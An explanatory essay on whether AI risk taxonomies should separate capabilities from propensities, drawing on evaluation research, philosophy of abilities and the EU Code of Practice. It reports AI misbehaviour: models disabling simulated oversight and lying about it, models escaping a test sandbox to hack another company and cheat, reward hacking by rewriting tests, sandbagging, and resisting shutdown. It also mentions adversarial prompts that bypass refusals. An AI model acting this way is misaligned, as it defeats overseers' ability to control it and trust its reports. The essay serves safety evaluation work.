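# Capabilities and Propensities in AI Risk Taxonomies: Whether to Separate Them, and What It Changes in Testing

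## Why a list of AI dangers has to decide about goals

An AI risk taxonomy is a sorted list of the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. Companies, governments and researchers use such lists to decide what to look for in a new system before its release. Many list abilities, such as breaking into computers, helping someone build a weapon or deceiving people. Some also list inclinations, such as seeking power or pursuing goals that nobody gave the system. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do when nothing forces the choice. Researchers disagree about whether one list should include both.

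Suppose a company has two models. Model A can write malicious code good enough to take over another firm's servers, but does so only when a user asks. Model B, while tidying files for a user, tries to break into a server it has no permission to enter, and fails because its code does not run. Strictly, only Model A belongs on a list of dangerous AI abilities, since Model B lacks the ability. But an engineer who read Model B's logs would reasonably be alarmed, because the next version may write better code. A list of abilities has no place to record that Model B tried to break in without being asked.

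The two properties do occur separately in practice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user do harm, and that a model may also break rules while trying to be helpful. Model B's pattern appears in laboratory tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but models that behave in such ways typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

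That was in February, and on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. They had both Model A's skill and Model B's inclination. A taxonomy that listed only abilities would have covered the hacking, but not the models' use of it against an outside company to cheat.

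### The working vocabulary

An evaluation is an empirical test of some property of a model. A threshold is a level of a measured property at which a company's or government's framework requires safeguards or a halt. What goes on the list matters in practice because a property that the taxonomy leaves out will probably get neither an evaluation nor a threshold.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI for harm, with the model providing some of the ability to cause it. Misalignment means that a model pursues objectives, or follows tendencies, that its developers and users did not intend. CSIS describes a range of misalignment, from a model that misses the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, to a model with a durable objective that is incompatible with human control. No study has so far demonstrated such an objective in a deployed frontier model.

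Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, steer or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, such a case would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Misalignment alone is not loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers will be able to control a model that robustly pursues what they intend, while outside safety measures might still control a misaligned one. They add that researchers disagree about whether any such measures could be enough for a highly capable system.

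A taxonomy that sorts risks by cause has an obvious place for unwanted goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 taxonomy, as Fortune (2025) reported it, has four headings: misuse, misalignment, mistakes (unexpected failures caused by flaws in design or training) and structural risks (conflicting incentives among several parties, such as countries or companies). Unintended goals go under misalignment. Their place is open to dispute when a taxonomy instead lists properties that evaluators are to test for in a single model, because someone then has to decide whether "seeks power" is the same kind of entry as "can write malicious code".

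### The division of 2023

The division between capabilities and propensities that is now disputed goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes. They defined extreme risks as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. They left out structural risks, which tests of a model reveal less about, and harm from models that do important work incompetently, for which they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were most relevant.

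For the risks that remained, misuse and misalignment, they proposed that developers assess how capable every frontier model is of causing extreme harm and how strong its propensity to do so is. Dangerous capability evaluations would measure capability, and alignment evaluations, which later writers often call propensity evaluations, would measure propensity.

The paper gives a list for each. Its table of dangerous capabilities, which the authors call non-exhaustive, has nine entries.

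| Capability | What the paper puts under it |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; evading detection inside a network; planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods; predicting how a lie will affect a person; keeping track of what to withhold; impersonating a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping people's beliefs, even towards untruths; getting people to do what they otherwise would not, unethical acts included |
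| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons, or helping to build new ones, for instance with usable instructions for a bioweapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps, adapting them to obstacles, and doing so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error |
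| AI development | Building new AI systems, dangerous ones included; adapting existing models; speeding up people who do such work |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, evaluation and deployment apart; knowing that it is a model, who trained it and where the servers probably are |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its local environment; earning money and buying computing power with it; running many other AI systems; copying out its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |

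Goals do not appear in the table. They appear in the other list, of behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for. Evaluators should find out whether the model:

- pursues long-term, real-world goals that differ from those its developer or user supplied;
- engages in power-seeking, which means acquiring resources or access, or resisting correction, beyond what the assigned task needs;
- resists being shut down;
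- can be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests;
- resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

The last item is the only one a developer would hope to find, and it shows that propensity is much broader than goals. If Model A writes malicious code for anyone who asks, it does badly on this item because it tends to comply, although nothing suggests that it has any aim of its own.

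So in 2023 the answer to the question about Models A and B was to keep two lists and run two sets of tests. The paper also explains how the lists join up, in a figure of the "ingredients for extreme risk". Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, describes the figure in words. Extreme harm takes several elements in combination: numbers 1 and 2, and either 3 or 4. The model may supply any of these, but so may the user, and the user can also outsource them to hired workers or to another AI system. Then something has to turn the combination to harm. That final ingredient comes from the model, as a failure of alignment, or from the user, as misuse, or from both. In symbols, with C for a capability, the condition is:

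C₁ and C₂ and (C₃ or C₄) and (misalignment or misuse)

Every term joined by an "and" is necessary, so without C₁ the harm does not happen, however badly disposed the model or the user may be. Only one half of the last bracket has to hold, so training all misalignment out of a model would not remove the risk from its users, nor would screening every user remove the risk from the model.

This explains the paper's heuristic that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. The evaluator makes that assumption without waiting to find out how the model is inclined, then checks whether its capabilities are sufficient. Model A is therefore highly dangerous if its code is good enough to cause harm on that scale, while Model B is not, whatever it attempted.

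Propensity matters again when the developer wants to release the model. Before a developer deploys a model that the heuristic marks as highly dangerous, the paper calls for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. An alignment result can therefore help to justify a release, but the model still counts as highly dangerous.

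The heuristic calls for caution with Model A but gives no guidance on Model B. A developer who followed only the heuristic would have no reason to act on a failed break-in until a later version had the skill to succeed. This gap was not intended, since the paper also asks developers to study weaker models for early warning signs and includes misalignment among the things to look for. But a framework that adopted only the heuristic would have the gap.

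### Where the lists strain

Most of the nine entries read as abilities. We can ask whether a model can find a software vulnerability or plan a project without knowing what it is inclined to do. The difficult entries are the few that matter mainly for misalignment.

The table defines deception as "the skills necessary to deceive humans", which a model could have without ever telling a lie. But "deception" also names an act, so the distinction between skill and act is easy to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes deception in its own table of proposed capabilities, but defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It also lists oversight evasion, defined as behaviours that circumvent or disable monitoring. According to a note, these definitions rest only on observable outputs and their effects, to avoid assuming anything about consciousness.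 That aim is sensible, but defining a capability by behaviour leaves unclear whether the entry covers a model that could deceive but does not.

Situational awareness also mixes ability with tendency. In the 2023 table, a model with this capability can tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in deployment, "allowing it to behave differently in each case". Most of the worry is about the different behaviour, which is a tendency rather than an ability. A model that recognised every test but acted exactly as it does in ordinary use would give evaluators little to fear from its situational awareness. The paper lists the capability because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. So the list of abilities already depends on assumptions about what a model might be inclined to do with them.

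The list of behaviours also has a weakness. The item "can be induced into collusion" is worded as a capability test. It describes what someone could get the model to do by trying, whereas the items on goals, power-seeking and shutdown describe what the model does.

Agency, which Shevlane and colleagues define mainly as how far a system's behaviour is directed at goals, appears in neither of their lists. They discuss it separately, treating a model's ability to pursue goals effectively as a matter of capability, and whether it is more goal-directed than its developer intended as a matter of alignment. Their example of the latter is a dialogue system that has learnt the goal of manipulating its user. A later list by Uuk and colleagues also mixes the two categories. They call it "capability-focused" but include self-preservation and the learning of unintended goals, and they concede in a footnote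 that capabilities are sometimes difficult to decouple from propensities.

The division is still useful despite these problems. It works well for misuse, because the user supplies the intention and the evaluator only needs to know what capability the model adds. It works less well for loss of control, because the model would have to supply both the intention and the capability, and nearly all the entries whose classification is doubtful matter for that case.

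### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether goals belong on a list of dangerous capabilities are often answering different questions.

One is the conceptual question of whether being able to do something is a different property from being inclined to do it. Models A and B suggest that it is, since each has one property without the other. Agency suggests that some of the terms in use refer to a mixture of the two.

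Capabilities and propensities can differ and still be hard to test separately. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the most challenging to build, because evaluators need assurance about how a model behaves across a wide range of settings. They note that when a language model says it does not object to being shut down, evaluators learn little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise considers it a significantly harder scientific problem to determine whether models will misbehave when they have the chance than to test what they can do. The two properties can also interfere with each other, since a model with enough situational awareness could behave well only while it is being tested.

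The third question is whether people deciding to approve a release or stop a training run should consider capability and propensity separately or combine them into one judgement. The 2023 paper does some of each. Its heuristic rates danger by capability alone, but it advises developers not to train models whose dangerous capabilities and misalignment are together enough for extreme risk. It also sketches a policy for sharing results between rival developers that treats the two separately. Developers would report important alignment problems promptly, but report capabilities only when they pass certain thresholds. Developers could set these thresholds high, because competitors could learn from detailed capability results that they are falling behind and be tempted to cut corners on safety.

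Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Doctors measure height and weight separately, yet combine them into a body mass index when they assess a patient. Someone could likewise favor measuring capability and propensity separately and combining them into a single rating. Someone else could agree that the concepts differ but want a single rating because they doubt that any test can isolate either one.

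## What separates an ability, a tendency, a goal and an incentive

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to repair a program until it passes all of its automated tests. The agent could cheat by rewriting the tests. If it can rewrite them so that they pass, it has the capability to cheat. If it does this in one job out of twenty without being asked, it has a propensity to cheat. If it finds some way to make the tests report success whatever the job, that suggests a goal. If its training rewarded every passing test without checking how the agent got it to pass, the training created an incentive to cheat. Evidence for one of these four may not be evidence for another.

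### Ability as success on trying

A system can do something once without having the ability to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls a fluky success. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each fragment of text at random. By luck, it could print any answer that a language model gives, but it would have hardly any abilities.

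Many philosophers have therefore tied ability to trying. Their conditional analysis, which some remarks by David Hume already suggest, is as follows:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

This definition fits the idea that someone can be able to do something without being at all inclined to do it. A locksmith can open her neighbour's door even if she would never want to, because the definition concerns only what would happen if she tried.

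The analysis goes wrong in both directions, however. It denies abilities to people who have them. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, but she can still make putts like that. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, add the example of a person who can do a handstand, though not while drunk or on a shaky boat. The usual defence distinguishes general from specific ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even far from a court, but she has the specific ability only with a racquet and ball at the service line. Similarly, an AI model without an internet connection may have the general ability to break into a server but lack the specific one, because it lacks an affordance, meaning access, a tool or a permission that the system gets in deployment.

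The analysis also grants abilities to people who lack them. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, so he has the ability on this analysis, but he cannot bring himself to choose. Vetter and Jaster make the same point with a woman in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, since she could only try if she were awake. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a repair in 2017, on which someone can do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried that action. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they do not explain what makes an action practically available to most of us and not to Lehrer's character.

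The view that an ability is simply a disposition to succeed when one tries faces two further problems that matter for AI. First, some abilities can be exercised without trying. A person who knows French may understand a nearby conversation while trying not to listen. Second, abilities differ in how often someone must succeed to have them. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. Vetter and Jaster use such cases to argue against the view. If the view were right, a capability would be a special kind of tendency, but it would still differ from an inclination to do the thing. Someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet without being disposed to do it, and many people are disposed to miss deadlines, which nobody would call an ability.

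Bolt's case is a reason to state the number of attempts in any claim about a dangerous capability. If a model's attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, an attacker who can make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company looking for a reliable assistant would say the same model cannot do the task.

### What "trying" means for a model

People know roughly what it means for a golfer to try, but it is much less clear what it means for a language model. Harding and Sharadin's main contribution is a definition of trying that does not depend on models having wills or intentions. They count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. The model is able to do the task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Background conditions include the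 wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model.

One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do a task. The model's output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and should otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" instead of the plus sign should not. Now suppose the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so the model would not be trying to add.

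To evaluate a capability in this way, a researcher gives the model many instances of the task under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs where the model was not trying, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. If it tried on only a few instances, the result is weak evidence.

The definition makes it possible to divide what a model does into two factors:

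rate of doing it = rate of trying × rate of success when trying

Suppose one model attempts an unrequested break-in on 2% of jobs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while another attempts one on 90% of jobs and succeeds in 2% of its attempts. Both break in on 1.8% of jobs, so an evaluator who recorded only the break-ins could not tell them apart. But better coding skills would make the second model far more dangerous and would make little difference to the first, which is already skilled and rarely tries.

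Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain the effects of training. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's preferences between its answers. After RLHF, a model produces hate speech in far fewer settings. They argue that, for most tasks, RLHF changes how often the model tries, but not how often it succeeds when it tries. Their evidence is that RLHF adjusts the model little compared with earlier training, that adversarial prompts get around it, and that further training (fine-tuning) easily undoes it. The same distinction applies to prompting methods. Showing a model a few worked examples can get it to try the intended task, while having it write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

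The test for trying has acknowledged limits. In some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so there may be no irrelevant change to test with. Two explanations can also fit every output a researcher could collect. The researcher may then have to look at the computations inside the model, where it is far from obvious what trying would look like.

Lehrer's red sweets example also applies to language models. Harding and Sharadin imagine RLHF that works perfectly, so that no prompt gets the model to try to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the training had removed the ability, yet the conditional might still be true. They suggest borrowing Mandelkern's repair and treating an action as practically available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This brings inclination back into the definition of ability, but a missing inclination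 counts as a missing ability only when no prompt works. The probability of an action depends on the prompt, so a model that refuses ordinary requests but complies with an adversarial one still has the ability.

That seems right for a model that people can reach only through prompts, but it would be a mistake for one whose parameters an attacker could steal and fine-tune. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if a little fine-tuning brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original was already capable of it. For assessing risk, a capability is best defined as what a system can do when someone sets it to the task with adequate prompting, tools and attempts. Evaluators use the term elicitation for their effort to bring out a model's best performance, and how much is adequate depends on what the people they are worried about could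 do.

Software outside the model does not change what the model itself can do. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would be unable to deliver such outputs, but the model could still produce them, just as a glass stays fragile inside its packaging.

### A tendency needs a range of situations

A propensity is what philosophers call a disposition, as is fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analyses of dispositions usually assume that we can identify the stimulus conditions of each one. A fragile glass, for example, breaks when something strikes it. The statement "this model is deceptive" describes a response but no stimulus. The model might mislead people when a user asks it to, when telling the truth would lower its score, or for no apparent reason.

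A propensity is what a system tends to do across a stated range of situations when nothing forces its choice. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a propensity test as one that examines how a model behaves when different actions are open to it, rather than whether it succeeds. Ordering a model to lie would therefore be a poor test of its honesty, as would a multiple-choice question whose options were all false.

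The range of situations in a test can determine its result. For example, a model might lie in 40% of situations where honesty would make it fail its task, and in 1% of all others. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would lie 20.5% of the time. On a test where only a tenth of the situations put honesty and success in conflict, the same model would lie 4.9% of the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tests of propensity because a single summary score is sensitive to the mix of situations behind it. It adds that many such tests rely on a model's account of what it would do, without putting it in a situation where the choice has consequences.

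Propensities also differ from capabilities in how they affect success. Greater programming skill makes a model more likely to finish a programming task, but many propensities make success less likely when they are too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option.

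How much bias a model can have without failing depends on the task. In another of their examples, a model that prefers red must choose between a red pot and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose the worse pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger. The formal model they build on this idea also covers capability, as the case with no upper limit.

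Not every propensity is best at a moderate level. For example, any tendency to sabotage users' work is undesirable. More of a capability is better only if the aim is to complete the task, since more hacking skill is worse for a hacker's victims.

### A goal predicts what happens when the route is blocked

A goal is an outcome that a system adjusts its actions to reach in different situations. Goals are one source of propensities, and a single goal can explain many of them.

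When the company makes the test files read-only, the coding agent that rewrote tests in the earlier example writes a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. When the company adds tests that the agent has not seen, the agent alters the script that reports the results. Anyone who suspected, after it rewrote the tests, that the agent was steering towards a report of success would have expected it to look for another route. The three behaviours could also be unrelated bad habits, but then there would have been no reason to expect a new one when the company blocked the last.

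In philosophy, a teleological explanation explains an action by the end it serves. Harding and Sharadin judge such explanations by how well they predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and their test for whether a model is trying to do something applies this idea to single outputs. Testing for a goal requires larger changes in circumstances. An evaluator can block the system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. The evaluator can then make the outcome occur anyway and see whether the system stops. A model that opens every reply with a compliment, whether or not the compliment could achieve anything, has a propensity but shows no sign of a goal.

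A goal in this sense need not be conscious, long-lasting or the model's own, since a user can supply one in a prompt. The worrying goals are those that neither the user nor the developer supplied. To find them, an evaluator has to vary the situation enough that the unwanted goal and the intended one lead to different actions. For example, an agent that aims to write working software and an agent that aims to pass the tests will behave identically as long as fixing the code properly is the easiest way to pass.

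A system that fails to find another route may have no goal, or it may have a goal but lack the ability to find that route. Evidence of goals will therefore tend to appear as systems become more capable, even if their goals have not changed. This is part of why agency, which Shevlane and colleagues left out of both their lists, is hard to place.

### An incentive belongs to the task

An incentive is a feature of a task, training process or environment that makes some behaviour advantageous. It is not a property of the model, and one can often find it without running a model.

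Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this precise with diagrams of cause and effect. Each diagram has a decision that an agent makes, features of the world that the decision may influence, and a score, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive over a feature if influencing that feature is a means of changing its score. In a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs through the feature:

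decision → feature → score

One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a reader and scores a point for every click. The posts influence the reader's opinions, which in turn influence what the reader clicks on, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions even if nobody intended it. The designer can remove the incentive by scoring the system on the clicks predicted from the reader's original opinions. The posts may still change the reader's mind, but doing so no longer raises the score.

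The analysis concerns what would pay for an agent that makes the best possible decision for its score. A real model may never discover the opportunity, or its training may have made it unlikely to take it. People easily run together three separate claims when they talk about power-seeking:

- In this task, gaining extra access would raise the score (a power-seeking incentive).
- Across these situations, this model gains access that its task does not need in 3% of runs (a power-seeking propensity).
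- When a user tells it to gain extra access, this model succeeds in half of its attempts (a capability that a power-seeking model could use).

We check a claim about an incentive by examining the task, but we have to observe the model to check a claim about its propensities. Mathematical results about what an optimal agent would do describe incentives, and they apply to a trained model's propensities only once someone shows that the model resembles such an agent.

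A propensity can also outlast the incentive that produced it. If rewriting tests earned rewards in training, a model may keep rewriting them for customers who give no rewards. An auditor who looked only at the deployment would find no incentive to cheat and might wrongly conclude that the model would not cheat. An auditor could also make the reverse mistake of finding an incentive in the training process and reporting it as a propensity of the model.

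### A test for sorting doubtful terms

The definitions suggest that an evaluator can make two comparisons with the same model to find out what kind of thing an entry on a list of AI dangers refers to.

1. Keep the instruction fixed and vary the situation. For the coding agent, this means asking for the same repair while changing whether cheating would help, or whether anyone seems to be watching. If the behaviour changes although the task is no harder, an inclination is at work.
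2. Keep the situation fixed and add an instruction to do the thing. If the model rewrites the tests only when someone tells it to, it had the skill and was not inclined to use it. If it tries in both cases, it has the inclination, and the share of attempts that succeed is a measure of its skill.

Attempts and successes need separate scores. Otherwise Model B, which tried to break into a server and failed, would look harmless. Some researchers already score attempts. Harding and Sharadin cite work on adversarial prompts in which Zou and colleagues count any "reasonable attempt" at a forbidden request as a success for the attacker, because models differ in whether they could give correct instructions.

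Instructing a model to do something can remove the behaviour the evaluator wanted to observe. Power-seeking, by definition, goes beyond what the assigned task needs. If an evaluator tells a model to acquire access, acquiring access becomes the assigned task. The run still measures the model's skill, but the model is no longer seeking power. A term therefore splits cleanly into an ability and a tendency when the behaviour it describes is still recognisably the same when requested.

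| Term | With the instruction, the evaluator measures | Without it, the evaluator measures | Does it split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How far the model can shift people's beliefs | How often it tries to shift them unasked | Yes |
| Deception | How well it can keep up a lie | How often it misleads people unasked | Yes, with one exception |
| Refusal of harmful requests | How well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones | How often it declines each kind | Yes |
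| Reward hacking | Whether it can find a flaw in the scoring | How often it exploits a flaw when it should be doing the task | Yes, if the scoring has a flaw |
| Situational awareness | Whether it can tell a test from real use | Whether it notices unasked, and whether it then behaves differently | Into three parts |
| Autonomy | How long a job it can finish without help | How often it acts without seeking approval | Only under more exact names |
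| Self-preservation | General skills, such as copying files | How often it resists shutdown | No skill of its own |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Whether it can still do the intended task | Which outcome it pursues in new situations | No |

Persuasion is the easiest case, since an essay written on instruction is just as persuasive as one written unprompted. But the evaluator still has to give the instruction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a low score could come from a lack of either skill or inclination.

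Deception can be separated into an ability and a propensity almost as well, and CeSIA lists it twice, once as a set of skills and once as a propensity to produce misleading output intentionally. An evaluator can test the ability by telling a model to keep a secret from a third person and seeing how well it does. The exception is deception of the evaluator, because if she asks the model to deceive her, she knows to look for a lie. Such a test can't reproduce the case that matters most for oversight, in which nobody expects one.

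Truthfulness combines a tendency with an ability. CeSIA defines it as a propensity to produce truthful outputs, but adds that it requires both honesty and knowledge. If a new model makes more true statements than an old one, it may be more honest, or it may just know more.

Refusing the right requests takes ability as well as inclination, because the model has to recognise when a question about fertiliser comes from a gardener and when it comes from a bomb-maker. A model that refuses both may be overcautious or unable to tell them apart. Asking it to label the requests instead of answering them helps to separate the two explanations.

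Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the task was for. It depends on an incentive, which the flaw creates, as well as a skill and an inclination. An agent with a clean record may therefore have been tested only where the scoring had no flaw to exploit. CeSIA mentions a run of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task. That run alone does not show whether the agent had the relevant research ability.

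Situational awareness has three parts because, like understanding French, it doesn't depend on trying. The first is the ability to answer correctly when asked whether a conversation is a test. The second is noticing without being asked, which a model with that ability may not do. This is neither a skill the model exercises on demand nor a choice, so it fits badly under both capability and propensity. The third is what the model does after noticing, which is a propensity in the ordinary sense.

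"Autonomy" covers an ability to work for a long time without help, an inclination to act without asking, and sometimes the permission to do so, which is an affordance. These can vary independently. For example, a very capable agent may check with its user before every purchase, while a less capable one may spend the whole budget without asking. Evaluators can measure each of them, but readers can't tell from a single entry for autonomy which one was measured.

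Instructing a model to preserve itself tests only general skills, such as copying files or disabling a monitoring program, which a list of capabilities would include anyway. The rest of self-preservation is a propensity, and it may not come from a goal of survival. A model halfway through a job may resist shutdown because shutdown would leave the job unfinished. Varying the situation is more informative here than adding an instruction. If the model resists only when it has work left to do, the assigned task explains its behaviour. If it also resists when another system will finish the work, or when there is no work, a goal of survival becomes a better explanation.

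Goal misgeneralisation involves a capability, a goal and a history of training at once, so it cannot be classed as only a capability or only a propensity. The term describes a system that learnt a goal which matched the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. Suppose an agent learns to leave mazes in which the exit is always a green door. In a new maze, where the exit is blue and a cupboard is green, it goes expertly to the cupboard. This failure is not a capability, because there is no skill of misgeneralising that an instruction could bring out. It is not just an inclination either, because the diagnosis requires the agent to have kept its skill at crossing mazes. If it had blundered into walls, we would say that it could not cope with the new maze. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore an explanation of behaviour rather than a kind of behaviour to count.

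### The objection that only behaviour is observable

Someone might object that these distinctions are empty because evaluators only observe behaviour. A capability score is the frequency of some output under one kind of prompt, and a propensity score is the frequency of some output under another. On this view, a model is just a set of probabilities for outputs given inputs, and "can" and "tends to" label parts of the same set.

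Capability and propensity are different properties, even though we know both only from behaviour. The same is true of fragility and solubility, which differ because glass breaks when something strikes it and sugar dissolves when it gets wet. Capability likewise concerns what a system does with instruction and help, while propensity concerns what it does without them.

Capabilities and propensities also respond to different causes. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make an explosive, but gives accurate instructions after an adversarial prompt that contains no chemistry. The model probably already knew the chemistry, and the prompt changed whether it tried. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capabilities and propensities together predicted models' behaviour better than either alone, which would be surprising if both measured the same thing.

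The objection does have force when a model fails even after being told to try. The model may lack the skill, it may be avoiding the request in a way that doesn't look like a refusal, or it may be underperforming deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. The same outputs can fit all three explanations. Better prompts, fine-tuning or examining the model's internals may show which is correct, but none is guaranteed to. Similarly, a doctor may be unable to tell whether a silent patient cannot speak or will not, but the two conditions are still different.

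## Where existing taxonomies and safety frameworks put goals

Most organisations that publish AI risk taxonomies now separate goals and power-seeking from capabilities. But their rules for when a company must act depend mainly on capabilities. A developer may therefore have to describe a model's propensities even though those propensities alone would not require further action.

Some of these schemes set commitments for companies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are the companies' own rules about which models need safeguards.

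Other schemes only classify. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that sorts risks collected from earlier taxonomies. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a paper about testing for power-seeking, reproduces two lists that researchers at AIRE drew up in 2025. Uuk and colleagues put their eight "capability-focused" properties in a single list.

| Scheme | Where goals and power-seeking go | What triggers action | Who tests what |
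|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In a list of propensities, beside lists of capabilities and affordances | Risk tiers based on capability, to which developers may add propensity | The developer, and usually outside evaluators, test capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects |
| AIRE's lists, from Azarm and colleagues | Power-seeking, reward hacking and deceptive alignment under propensities | Nothing | No assigned tests |
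| MIT AI Risk Repository | In a subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, beside one for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | No assigned tests |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A harmful propensity is one of three conditions for loss of control | Nothing | No assigned tests |
| Uuk and colleagues | Self-preservation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation share a list with abilities | Nothing | Three of the authors rated 19 existing studies |
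| OpenAI | In research categories, two of which cover "ability and propensity" | High and Critical capability thresholds | OpenAI tests capabilities in three tracked areas |
| Google DeepMind | Under "instrumental reasoning", an ability that a model would need to undermine control | Capability levels | Google DeepMind tests situational awareness and stealth |

### The EU's three lists

An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other features of the model or its setting. The propensities are:

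- "misalignment with human intent";
- "misalignment with human values", such as disregard for fundamental rights;
- a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure where information came from;
- "discriminatory bias";
- "lack of performance reliability";
- "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests;
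- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking";
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI models or systems.

A couple of these are doubtful. Lack of reliability looks more like a missing ability than an inclination, and a model may hallucinate because it lacks knowledge. But the drafters handle several difficult terms well. They list the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity. They also divide autonomy, putting the ability to operate autonomously under capabilities and the degree of autonomy that human overseers allow under affordances.

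The glossary partly undoes this by defining deception only as behaviour, in almost the same words as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It therefore leaves the same doubt about a model that could deceive people but never does.

These lists help developers identify risks. Developers must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and at that stage capability takes priority. The Code requires them to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", though the tiers may also incorporate propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a developer can choose other criteria, except for four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

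A developer must therefore have capability tiers for loss of control, but it may leave power-seeking out of them. This is odd because the Code itself describes misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible sources of this risk. The likely reason is that the AI Act legally defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A weak model's tendencies do not create a systemic risk under this definition, however bad they are.

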